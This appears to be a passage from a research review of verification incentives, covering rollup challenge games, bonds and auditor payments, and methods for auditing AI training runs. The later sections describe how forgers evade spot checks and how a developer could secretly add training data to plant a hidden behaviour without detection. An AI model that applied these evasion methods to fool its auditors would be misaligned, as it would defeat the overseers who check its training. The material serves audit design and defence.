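The obvious response is to raise the challenger's reward. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes what happens if the challenger's reward is the claimant's stake, R. (A rollup moves computation off a blockchain and posts only the results, in this case with optimistic verification.) Challengers adjust how often they check until claimants, too, are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. For a lie worth G, challengers then check a share G/(R + G) of claims. The table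 applies this formula to a lie worth $10 million and a check that costs $5,000.

| Stake and reward | Claims that are false | Claims that challengers check | False claims that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | 99% | 5.0 in 10,000 claims |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 91% | 4.5 in 10,000 claims |
| $10 million | 0.05% | 50% | 2.5 in 10,000 claims |

A stake 100 times as large reduces false claims by a factor of 100 but only halves the number that get through, because challengers check less when they expect to find fewer false claims. If the extra penalty goes to someone other than the challenger, the model predicts fewer checks but no fall in false claims.

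Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to it more than predicted. A larger stake may therefore do more good than the table suggests.

Penalising checkers who miss a false claim also helps. A penalty of L lowers the rate of false claims from C/R to C/(R + L), so a $100,000 penalty would cut it from 5% to 2.5%. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, finds that checkers with little or nothing at stake would rather guess than pay to check.

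Adding checkers can make false claims more common, because each checker relies on the others and expects only a share of the reward. Mamageishvili and Felten calculated an example in which a check costs $1, the stake is $1 million and $1 billion could be stolen. A single checker looks at 99.9% of claims, while each of twelve checkers looks at only 44%. The chance that at least one of the twelve looks at a claim is still 99.9%, but false claims rise from 0.9 to 5.3 per million. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few checkers as possible, with some spare in case one goes offline.

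All these figures are for checkers who care only about money. A university laboratory, a rival or an angry customer may check for other reasons, so Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than their model.

### Planted errors, random audits and paid checkers

The dilemma arises because checkers expect to find no errors, so Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, TrueBit, plants some. Whoever performs a computation prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and publishes the hashes of both. A random draw then determines which answer they submit, and on average it picks the wrong one once in a thousand tasks. Checkers learn the result of the draw only after they have decided whether to challenge. Anyone who catches a planted error wins a jackpot, and the customer still receives the correct answer.

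If a check costs $5,000 and only one task in a thousand has a planted error, the jackpot must be about $5 million to cover the cost of all the checks. A prize that large could tempt one person to pose as several challengers and claim several shares (a Sybil attack), so Teutsch and Reitwießner shrink the total payout as more people challenge. If k people challenge, each receives the jackpot divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹. One person posing as three would get three quarters of the jackpot, while a single honest challenger would get all of it. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the price of the computation, mostly to keep enough checkers interested.

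Planted errors suit a long series of similar claims, such as benchmark results or a model's replies. They are of little use for a claim about one training run or one break-in, because an organiser would have no similar claims to hide a false one among.

Planted errors also work only if someone can tell whether a checker's report is right, and checkers may be dishonest. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine planted items with peer prediction, a method that pays each checker according to how their report compares with other people's. In their design, checkers earn the most by checking honestly, earn enough to cover the cost of checking, and can't expect a profit without doing the work. This depends on the other checkers being honest, although the design tolerates some who are not.

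An organiser can instead audit a random share of claims, whether or not the audits make money. This keeps the chance of being caught above zero even when nobody lies. But if the organiser audits 10% of claims and each audit detects 80% of lies, a liar has only an 8% chance of being caught, and deterring a $10 million lie takes a stake of $115 million. In *EigenAI*, Alves and colleagues provide for "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen operators generate a reply again for a small payment from customers' fees. Nobody loses their stake from a light audit alone, but a mismatch can lead to a formal challenge. If the challenge succeeds, the challengers and the committee are paid out of the slashed stake. *OVIG* requires a penalty at least as large as the audit committee's fee, so a cheat who gets caught pays for that audit, but the fee for an audit that finds nothing must come from somewhere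 else.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* by Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) describes a way to audit a training run without repeating all of it. The verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stages, which make up a smaller share of the work as the run gets longer. The method aims only to make cheating unprofitable. A developer that skips much of the training is likely to be caught, while one that skips very little may not be, but also saves very little. This is enough against a developer that wants to save on computing costs. It gives less protection against one that wants to hide a single forbidden step, such as a short period of training on stolen data, because even a short step can be valuable.

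Paying for every check avoids the dilemma if the payer can tell whether the checker did the work. Mamageishvili and Felten use an attention test to check this. The claimant first publishes a random number in scrambled form and keeps its answer hidden. A checker must respond only if a hash of that number and the correct answer falls below a certain value. Nobody can tell whether a response is due without first calculating the answer, and a checker who gets it wrong loses a stake.

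If a check costs $5,000, and a checker earns $50,000 for a correct response to a test and loses $200,000 for a wrong one, then checking beats guessing when more than 2% of claims are tests, because 2% of the $250,000 difference is $5,000. But at 2%, a checker earns an average of only $1,000 per claim, which is less than the check costs, so no one would take the job. The work breaks even when 10% of claims are tests. On average, the scheme then pays the full cost of every check, and every claim gets checked.

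Testing only one of several checkers at a time costs less but requires larger penalties. *Looking for Attention* (2025) models each checker's chance of being tested as the overall test rate divided by the number of checkers. With five checkers and a test on one claim in ten, each has a 2% chance of being tested, so the penalty for inattention must be at least $250,000 to justify a $5,000 check.

A paid checker also needs protection from the party it checks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings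 rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully. This is strong evidence that a checker's independence matters, although a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than most claims about AI.

### When the judge may be wrong

So far, a challenger who finds a real error has always won. If the decision-maker rules correctly with probability a, a challenger who is right gains on average

aR − (1 − a)B − C,

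where B is the challenger's own bond. With R and B both at $100,000, the gain before costs is $80,000 if the judge is right 90% of the time and $20,000 if the judge is right 60% of the time. A check that costs $30,000 would be worthwhile in front of the better judge and a waste of money in front of the other.

An unreliable judge also makes the verifier's dilemma worse, because the challenger pays for every check but earns a reward only when a claim is false and the judge agrees that it is.

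| Chance of a correct ruling | Average gain if the challenger is right, before costs | Average gain from a baseless challenge | Share of claims that must be false before a $5,000 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | −$100,000 | 5% |
| 90% | $80,000 | −$80,000 | 6.25% |
| 60% | $20,000 | −$20,000 | 25% |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | Never pays |

If the judge is right 60% of the time, up to a quarter of all claims could be false before anyone had a financial reason to check them.

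Lowering the challenger's bond makes correct challenges more rewarding, but it also encourages baseless ones, whose average gain is (1 − a)R − aB. With the same judge and a bond of $50,000, a correct challenger would gain an average of $40,000 before costs, but someone who challenged a true claim would gain $10,000. If checking costs $5,000, the bond must be between about $67,000 and $137,500 to discourage baseless challenges and still reward correct ones. If the judge is right 90% of the time, any bond between about $11,000 and $850,000 will do. A more accurate judge therefore allows a smaller bond, which more challengers can afford.

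*VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same reasoning to decide who should appeal. Several verifiers repeat a model's computation, and a provider whose result they reject can ask for a second group to check it. The appeal costs the provider a fixed amount, and a provider who wins gets back twice that amount, so appealing is worthwhile only if the provider has a better than even chance of winning. The paper proves that honest providers have such a chance and dishonest ones do not, as long as enough verifiers are honest. If up to 5% of honest results fall outside the permitted difference, just over 55% of verifiers must be honest.

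An appeal is less useful if the new judges make the same mistakes as the old ones. Shi and Joo therefore require judges who are independent of one another and do not share assumptions that would hide an error. This could be hard to arrange if the judges are AI models trained on similar data.

Large stakes deter liars, but they also drive away honest claimants when the judge is unreliable. Yao and colleagues note that a claimant's fee must cover both the cost of the computation and the expected loss from being slashed by mistake. If judges wrongly slashed 1% of honest claimants, a $10 million stake would add $100,000 to the expected cost of each honest claim, and a $190 million stake would add $1.9 million.

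### Sharing the reward

Several challengers may find the same error, and some of them may be working for the claimant. A claimant who expects to be exposed can challenge its own claim under another name and win back part of its deposit. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether a scheme can prevent this and still pay honest challengers. Their two goals are that, when a claim is false, no honest challenger loses money on average and the claimant and its allies lose at least a set share of the deposit.

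To make sure the cheats lose something, the scheme pays only part of the deposit to challengers and destroys the rest. If a fraction φ of the challengers are the claimant's allies, and the cheats must lose at least a fraction η of the deposit, the share paid out can be at most (1 − η)/φ or 1, whichever is smaller.

Lee and colleagues first consider schemes that reward a single winner, usually the first valid challenge to be processed. Their results depend on who decides the order:

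- If the claimant sells the first place, its allies can outbid everyone, because they are paying their own side. Honest challengers never win and lose whatever they spent on checking.
- If an outsider sells the first place, challengers bid against one another until the price is close to the value of the reward. The winner has almost nothing left to pay for the check.
- If a fair lottery picks the winner, honest challengers can break even, but only if there are not too many of them. The total reward must be at least N times the initial cost of checking, plus the cost of carrying one dispute to the end, where N is the number of challengers.

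If all valid challengers share the reward equally, there is no first place to pay for, and their order hardly matters. But each challenger must then carry a dispute to the end, so the reward has to cover the costs of checking and disputing for all N challengers.

Suppose the deposit is $100,000, the initial cost is $2,000 and the processing cost is $1,000. If 49% of the challengers are on the cheats' side and the cheats must still lose at least 60% of the deposit, the scheme can pay out at most 0.4/0.49, or 81.6%, of the deposit, which is $81,633. That amount supports about 40 challengers under the lottery ((81,633 − 1,000)/2,000) and about 27 under equal sharing (81,633/3,000).

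This is surprising, because Lee and colleagues present equal sharing as the design that scales better. They base this on a lemma that the necessary deposit depends only on the number of colluders, not on the total number of challengers. The lemma assumes that the number of colluders stays fixed while honest challengers join. The colluders' share then falls, so the scheme can pay out more of the deposit and support the newcomers. But once it is paying out the whole deposit, every additional challenger again requires a larger deposit.

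In the same example, the deposit can cope with at most 13 colluders. The model assumes that colluders are always a minority, so 13 colluders implies at least 27 challengers. The lemma applies only while more than 40% of challengers are colluding, which with 13 colluders limits it to 32 challengers. The scheme can support 33 by paying out the whole deposit, but a 34th would require a larger one. The authors acknowledge that the deposit depends on the number of challengers when collusion falls below 40%, but their conclusion is easy to read as more general than it is.

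The main advantage of equal sharing is that it works even when the claimant or an outsider controls the order of challenges. Lee and colleagues say that most public blockchains today order transactions by economic interest. But the system must be able to process every valid challenge before the window closes. A designer could also require only that at least one honest challenger break even. Many more people could then take part, but the scheme would depend on one of them being willing and able to pay for the check.

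Lee and colleagues count only what challengers spend on a claim that turns out to be false. If one claim in twenty is false, a challenger pays the initial cost of $2,000 twenty times, or $40,000, for each false claim found. With the same deposit and share of colluders, the lottery would then support two challengers and equal sharing would support one.

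## Can the richer side win a dispute it should lose?

Even with a fair referee, an honest party forfeits if it runs out of money, computing power or time before the dispute ends, and the false claim stands. The best-studied disputes of this kind are in optimistic rollups, which post the results of transactions to a blockchain such as Ethereum. A result becomes final after about a week unless someone challenges it, in which case a program on Ethereum referees the dispute by bisection.

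An attacker who got a false result accepted could take other users' money. In February 2025 the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

### Many false claims against one true one

Suppose an attacker posts 1,000 different false results under 1,000 names, and one honest party posts the correct result. The honest party would win any of these disputes if it could finish it. But if the referee hears them one after another and each takes a week, the last one ends after 19 years, and nobody can withdraw money until then. If the referee hears them all at once, the honest party must answer 1,000 opponents in the same week and pay a fee to record every move. Once it can't keep up, it misses a deadline and loses to a false claim.

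*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) points out that these are the two ways of handling several parties that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed in 2013. Limiting the number of participants would avoid both problems but also shut out honest newcomers.

Disputes take so long because the referee cannot tell whether a silent party is stalling or having its messages blocked. Rollups allow a week for blocked messages to get through, since people in the Ethereum community widely believe that within seven days users would notice and stop even an attacker who controlled the blockchain. If each of 60 moves had its own week, a dispute could last more than a year. Rollups therefore give each side a single allowance of time for all its moves, much like a chess clock.

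Matching the false claims against one another in a knockout tournament would be quicker. Half of them would drop out in each round, and the honest party would face only one opponent at a time. However, the attacker could also enter the correct result under a false name and deliberately defend it badly, so that the referee eliminated it.

### Committing to the whole history

In 2022, Nehab and Teixeira found a way to prevent this. Each party commits to every intermediate state of the computation and the final result by publishing the root of a Merkle tree built from all the states. Nehab and Teixeira call this root a computation hash. In the earlier 16-step example, the claimant would have committed to all 16 numbers before the referee asked about any of them. Whenever the referee asks for a number, the party must prove that its answer belongs to the history it committed to.

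Someone who has committed to the correct history therefore can't give a wrong answer later. They can refuse to answer, but then anyone else may answer for them, because the referee checks the answer regardless of who sent it. Arbitrum gives the example of two honest strangers, Alice and Charlie. If Alice goes offline during a dispute, Charlie can take over.

Only one history is correct, so all honest parties compute the same hash and can defend it together. The attacker has to invent a different history and deposit a bond for each false claim.

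### What the defence costs

Optimism's design uses only the hash of the final state as a claim and requires a bond for every move. Arbitrum's current protocol, BoLD, uses computation hashes instead. In both, the honest side must answer all the false claims at once. Dave also uses computation hashes but arranges the claims in a kind of tournament.

According to Nehab and colleagues, in Optimism the honest side needs at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose, and in BoLD at least 13.4%. In Dave, they write, its costs grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's losses. They work for Cartesi, where they developed Dave as a rival to BoLD, and they took the percentages for Optimism and BoLD from earlier analyses. They also write that an attacker would beat BoLD's defenders if it were 6.5 times better funded, but the 13.4% figure implies about 7.5 times.

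Arbitrum's figures probably explain the mismatch. It calculates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 spent on defence, even when Ethereum's fees are high. The defence costs 15.5% of what the attacker spends, or 13.4% of the two sides' combined spending. Optimism's 51% may also be a share of the total, in which case the honest side would have to spend slightly more than the attacker. The company Zealynx puts a defender's exposure on Optimism at about 109% of the attacker's capital, or 52% of the total.

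In BoLD, the ratio of the attacker's costs to the honest side's depends on the size of the bonds. A dispute can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, so the parties commit to a coarse history first and then to finer ones, much as they do with checkpoints in Verde. Arbitrum lists bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether (Ethereum's currency) for the three levels. An attacker who makes 1,000 false claims at the top level deposits 3.6 million ether and can force the honest side to deposit 1,000 second-level bonds, or 555,000 ether. To keep the attacker's costs several times higher, each bond must be several times larger than the one below it.

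A better ratio therefore requires a larger top bond. For a ratio of 1,000 to 1, it would have to be a million ether, or $2.56 billion at the price Arbitrum used. Even with the present bonds, contesting one false claim through all three levels ties up 4,234 ether, or about $10.8 million at that price. (In places, Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives a ratio of 10 to 1 and challenge bonds of 1,110 ether instead, although the same page also lists the bonds of 555 and 79.)

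Dave needs much smaller bonds because the honest side never faces more than a few opponents at once. In the version its authors recommend, a dispute runs like this:

1. The referee sorts the claims into groups of four, and each claim plays the other three in its group at the same time. A round lasts 18 hours.
2. Any claim that doesn't win all its matches gets a mark against it.
3. The referee forms new groups, putting claims with similar numbers of marks together. This stops the attacker from sacrificing some false claims to keep others unmarked.
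4. A claim with 21 marks is out. The honest claim can survive a few marks, which it may get if the attacker blocks its messages.

An attacker who makes a million false claims, each with a bond of 3 ether, loses 3 million ether. The honest side plays three matches in each of 47 rounds, at about 0.05 ether per match, so it spends about 7 ether plus its own bond of 3. Nehab and colleagues compare this with BoLD, both in its current form and in a single-level version.

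| Design | Honest side's bond | Its other costs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 ether | 3,000 ether | 1 week |

Dave reports that disputes finish in two to five challenge periods of a week each. A dispute over a single false claim can take 21 rounds, or nearly 16 days, and one over a million false claims can take 35 days. If the attacker also blocks messages for a total of a week, the million-claim dispute can take 50 days, or just over seven periods.

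The upper figures rest on simulation. What the authors proved is that the number of rounds stays below

13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N),

where N is the number of claims, G the size of a group and K the number of marks that eliminates a claim. With a million claims, groups of four and 21 marks, that allows up to 312 rounds, or almost eight months. To find the real worst case, they searched every strategy open to an attacker with up to 4,096 claims and somewhat fewer marks. One simple strategy always delayed the dispute at least as long as any other, and they calculated its effect for larger attacks. This is good evidence, but someone could still find a worse strategy for a million claims.

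### Cheap bonds and cheap delays

Shoup, who helped design BoLD, replied to Dave's designers in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. He argues that the fair comparison for Dave is one-level BoLD, since Dave relies on a cryptographic proof for the last step and BoLD could do the same.

Shoup works out the best bond for that version. If the attacker can spend T and each bond is B, the attacker can make T/B false claims. If each costs the honest side P to refute, its total cost, including its own bond, is at most

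(T/B) × P + B.

A larger bond reduces the number of false claims but is itself a burden. The total cost of the defence is lowest, at 2√(TP), when the bond B is √(TP). With T at 3 million ether and P at 1.3 ether, the bond should be about 2,000 ether and the defence would cost about 4,000. This defence would cost 400 times as much as in Dave, but an attacker would still have to spend 750 times as much as the defenders.

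In return, BoLD limits the delay. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* puts the maximum at two challenge periods plus two days for a council to intervene, however many false claims there are. Shoup points out that in Dave, one false claim with a 3-ether bond can delay everyone's withdrawals by an extra 1.75 days, even if the attacker blocks no messages. His estimate is generous to Dave, because he assumed the 10-hour rounds of a faster variant proposed in the Dave paper. With 18-hour rounds, the extra delay would be 8.75 days.

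Whether 3 ether is enough to discourage this depends on how much ether users are waiting to withdraw. Shoup estimates that the extra 1.75 days would cost users about 1.4 ether in lost interest at the usual rate of withdrawals, 24 ether if the attacker picked a moment when someone was withdrawing 100,000 ether, and about 200 ether if everyone wanted to leave at once.

He also suggests a way to cap the cost. Once an attacker has made about ten false claims, the honest side would stop arguing and produce a cryptographic proof of the whole result, so it would never need more than 1.8 ether. This works because proofs of ordinary transactions have become cheap, though proofs of AI training have not.

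### Paying to keep a move out of the record

A rich attacker can also try to make the honest side run out of time. A move counts only when it appears in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its record every 12 seconds. The proposer who assembles each block chooses what goes in it, so an attacker could bribe proposers to leave out the honest side's moves.

Berger and colleagues, three of whom work for BoLD's developer, Offchain Labs, model this as a series of auctions. For each block the defender offers the proposer a fee to include its next move. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. A week has about 50,000 blocks and a BoLD dispute takes up to 60 moves, so the defender has to win 60 blocks and the attacker has to win 49,941. With T blocks, N moves and a defender's budget of D, the attacker can be sure of winning only with a budget of at least

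D × (T − N + 1)/N.

The defender's best plan is to offer a sixtieth of its budget in every block. To win, the attacker must match that offer almost 50,000 times, which takes 832 times the defender's budget. If the attacker is willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what it could steal from Arbitrum, the defender needs $12 million, or $200,000 per move.

The long window therefore helps the poorer side. With a one-day window (7,200 blocks), the same formula would require the defender to have $84 million.

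The defender also benefits because about 2% of independent proposers use standard software that includes the transactions with the highest fees. To keep a move out of one of their blocks, the attacker must fill the rest of the block with its own transactions, at about 60 times the defender's cost. This lowers the defender's required budget to $5.6 million. Under a proposed change to Ethereum, around 20 people could each add transactions to a block, and the attacker would have to bribe them all. The defender would then need about $600,000 to be almost certain of winning.

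The model leaves out the extra fee Ethereum charges when blocks are full, which makes it harder to keep filling them. It also leaves out attackers who force the defender to make more moves by starting several disputes at once.

### Finding the money and getting it back

Even a defender that is sure to win has to pay up front, so an attacker can try to exhaust the honest side's resources. *BoLD* (2024), the paper that introduced the protocol, names two protections against this: an attacker should need far more resources than the honest side, and honest parties should be able to pool theirs.

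In BoLD, anyone can open a pool to fund the bond for a particular claim. Others can repeat the computation and, if they get the same result, add money until the pool covers the bond. They have about 6.4 days to do this. They don't need to trust the organiser, because the pool can back only the claim they have checked.

After a win, the honest side gets its bonds back in full, and the Arbitrum Foundation plans to refund the fees for recording moves. Defenders who put up challenge bonds also share 1% of what the attacker loses. Arbitrum keeps this reward small to limit the collusion that Lee and colleagues studied, in which an attacker also backs the honest side. Refunds take some administration because, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, the program can identify the correct final result but not which lower-level bonds supported it.

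Refunding an honest party at the end of a dispute doesn't help if it runs out of money before then. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a protocol that pays each round's rewards before the next round starts and uses them as bonds for about twice as many disputes in that next round. An honest party that begins with one dispute could deal with 1,023 opponents in ten rounds without putting more of its own money into bonds.

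### A small evaluator against a large developer

Suppose an evaluator with $500,000 disputes a claim by a developer that is willing to spend $50 million. At BoLD's ratio of 6.46 to 1, the evaluator could withstand only $3.2 million of spending. To withstand the full $50 million, it would need allies with another $7.2 million, or rules under which its costs grew much more slowly than the developer's.

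Those who write the rules can influence that ratio. A developer can release a million pages of logs at little expense, while the evaluator has to pay people to read them. The rules could make the developer commit to one account at the start and pay a deposit each time it raises a new point that needs an answer, which would work like the bonds in a rollup. Giving each side a fixed amount of time would also stop the developer from dragging out the dispute while it keeps selling the model, but the evaluator needs enough time at the start to find money and allies.

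Pooling would let universities, rival companies and customers back the same challenge, provided they could check it for themselves. They can in a rollup, because the data are public, but few outsiders could if the developer kept its data and weights secret.

Reimbursement would have to cover more than it does in BoLD, where Arbitrum does not refund the cost of computing. Arbitrum considers that cost negligible because the most demanding part of a dispute costs about $2.50 on a rented server. For an evaluator that has to repeat part of a training run or pay specialists to read logs, that work would be the main expense.

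The guarantees behind these designs depend on a referee that can check every step mechanically. With such a referee, an honest party wins every dispute it can afford to see through, so extra disputes use up its money and time but don't make the referee more likely to rule against it. With a fallible judge, each extra dispute adds another chance of a wrong ruling. If the judge is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an honest evaluator that has to win ten disputes has only a 35% chance of winning them all, even if someone else pays its costs.

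Honest parties can defend a rollup together because they all arrive at exactly the same history. For a training run, this works only if every party's chips round numbers the same way. After an incident, two honest investigators would write different reports, so comparing hashes could not show that they were on the same side. A hash also could not stop someone paid by the developer from joining the challengers and deliberately arguing their case badly.

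## Can a claim about a training run be checked while the data and weights stay secret?

Settling a dispute about a training run step by step requires the claimant to open the run to its challenger, and an AI company has strong reasons to refuse. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and the data and code would help a rival build another. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, expects commercial concerns to make developers reluctant to reveal such records. Governments also worry about military and intelligence secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state that reveals enough to prove it is keeping an agreement may weaken itself.

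A cryptographic proof could in principle verify a claim while keeping everything secret, but proving each step is still far too slow for a large run. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce how much the inspector needs to see, or to have a machine examine the secret material for the inspector.

### Repeating a few stages

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for settling who trained a model when two parties both claim it. A thief may have the finished weights but no record of the training that produced them. The developer therefore saves checkpoints during training and records its settings and which data it used between checkpoints. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. To allow for rounding, the verifier accepts any difference below a set limit.

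To save computing power, the verifier repeats only some stages. It can choose them at random or choose those in which the weights changed most, because a forged record was expected to contain unusually large changes. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

Other researchers soon disputed this. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found forgeries that took far less computation than earlier ones. All seven original authors took part in that work. The limit on rounding differences was looser than many honest stages needed, which left room for false ones, and a forger could influence which stages the verifier checked. The experiments used small image-recognition models. A limit that varied with the size of each change stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues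 concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of the mathematics of training.

### How many spot checks are enough

If a fraction f of the stages is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false stage is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of stages that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
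| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false stage, the verifier needs to check about 3/f stages at random, where f is the share of stages that are false. The length of the run hardly matters for a given share. If 1% of the stages are false, about 300 checks are enough whether the run has 10,000 stages or a million. But a developer that falsifies only one stage out of 10,000 will get past 300 checks 97% of the time.

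The formula also assumes that the forger cannot predict which stages the verifier will check. If the verifier always checks the stages with the largest changes, a forger who knows this can do those stages honestly and invent the rest. The chance of detection then falls from 95% to zero, no matter how many stages are false.

Random checks fail in the same way if the forger learns, before finishing the record, which stages will be checked. They also fail if a program calculates the stages from the record alone, because the forger can keep making trivial changes to the record until a version escapes detection. If each version has a 95% chance of being detected, this takes about 20 attempts on average. To prevent it, the developer has to commit to the whole record before anyone draws the stages, and the draw must use a random number that the developer can neither predict nor influence.

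### Testing what a model has just seen

A thief forges a training record to avoid the expense of training, but a developer that has used forbidden data has already paid for its training and may be willing to spend a lot more to hide what it did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "Proof-of-Training-Data" to catch such developers.

Their main test relies on the way a model briefly memorises what it has just read. The model's loss on a passage measures how badly it predicts the text. The verifier calculates

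memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage.

Suppose a model's loss on unseen text averages 3.0. Its loss on a passage it has not yet trained on should also be about 3.0, which gives a memorisation score of about zero. If the loss is 2.8 just after the model trains on the passage, the score is 0.2, and it then fades as training continues. A checkpoint that really came from the declared data should therefore show a jump in the score for that data, while an invented checkpoint should not.

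Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and found it more clearly in models with up to a billion parameters. Using only 1% of the data, the test detected invented checkpoints and usually detected when the developer had skipped some of the declared text. The test added 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting the repetition of any suspicious stages.

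The scheme also requires the developer to calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Any change to the data would alter both, so the developer could not finish a run and then find another dataset to fit the result. The rule also prevents a developer from secretly training on its own scraped data before training on the approved data, a trick that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes.

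The memorisation test cannot detect data that the developer leaves out of its declaration, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added text to one stage of training, the test did not detect it. Repeating the stage revealed the addition, and an unusually large change in the weights indicated which stage to repeat. But they concede that a developer could add a modest amount of data in a few stages without being caught, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

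The rule about data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the data in advance. Developers now rely on this kind of training for models that reason at length or act as agents.

### Committing first and drawing afterwards

*OVIG* (2026) deals with forgers who can predict which stages will be checked. The company doing the training publishes a hash of all its saved states before a public random number decides which stages a committee will repeat. The committee also compares the results in more detail than Proof-of-Learning, which reduces the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance that can hide a large error in a few weights. OVIG compares gradients, which show how each weight would change at the next step, and looks at the whole distribution of differences.

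Its designers attacked several methods by nudging a model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within each method's limits. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model.

| Check | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memorisation test | 86% |
| Proof-of-Learning, checkpoint at every step | 0% |
| Proof-of-Learning, checkpoint every 2,000 steps | 100% |
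| OVIG, checkpoint every 2,000 steps | 0% |

Testing the finished model would not have helped. In a similar attack on an image-recognition model, the model made all ten errors the attacker had chosen, but its overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Choi and colleagues because it used their memorisation test without the repeated stages they combine it with. OVIG's zeros also apply only to stages the committee opens. In the setting its designers recommend, a run of a million steps has 500 stages, and the committee opens and repeats 25. If five stages were false, the committee would have only a 23% chance of opening at least one of them, so the scheme depends on a deposit to deter cheating.

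More checks also mean more false alarms. OVIG usually rejected at most 0.1% of honest stages, but it rejected 1.1% in the worst case, when the designers set the limits on one dataset and used them on another. At that worst-case rate, if these errors were independent, an honest company facing 25 checks would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm.

With five committee members, this setting adds 14.3% to the run's computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage by a factor of nearly 2,000, to about 50 gigabytes. But these figures come from fine-tuning about 25 million of the model's parameters, a tiny job compared with training a leading model. OVIG makes spot checks much harder to cheat, but it doesn't make them more private, because the committee sees the data and weights it checks.

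### A data centre that both sides trust

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to keep the secrets from the inspector. The developer would hand over only hashes, and would load the matching data and weights onto a cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the same idea for agreements between states. A check might run like this:

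1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes.
2. After the run, the inspector draws some stages at random.
3. The developer loads the data, code and checkpoints for those stages onto the trusted cluster, which compares them with the published hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the stages and tests the data against the agreed rules.
5. The inspector receives a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", and both sides watch the machines being wiped.

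The cluster used for checking can be much smaller than the developer's. Suppose a run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and was divided into 10,000 equal stages. Repeating 300 of them would take 648,000 chip-hours, which 500 similar chips could do in 54 days. If the inspector could not get similar chips, the developer could repeat a chosen stage on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, as in Verde, until the remaining piece was small enough to check.

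The inspector never reads the secret data, but needs experts who can examine the chips, the building and every program that runs there. Either side could plant a device to copy the weights or falsify the result. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Some existing chips have a sealed mode that runs only code both sides have approved, but it may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

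Secrecy also makes a failed check hard to argue about. The developer may blame a rounding difference, and an inspector who has seen only the word "fail" cannot check that explanation. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on further tests that the cluster could run after a failure. A politician or judge would still have to rely on the experts who approved the software.

### Showing that nothing else was trained

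Suppose two countries agree to declare every large training run, and one later says that it has made no undeclared runs. This negative claim is much harder to check than a positive one such as "this run produced these weights". A developer can support the positive claim by opening its records, and a challenger can refute it by finding one false stage. But a run that never happened has no records to open, and every spot check of the declared runs could pass while a secret run went on elsewhere.

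Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. A country that hides a secret run well is safe if the challenger must produce evidence of it, but an honest country may have no way to prove its innocence if the burden falls on the accused.

Compute accounting offers a way out. A large run needs thousands of chips for months, so an inspector can ask what all the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts:

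- checking that the declared models and their outputs came from the declared work;
- checking that the declared models, data and code obey the rules;
- checking that the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- checking that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

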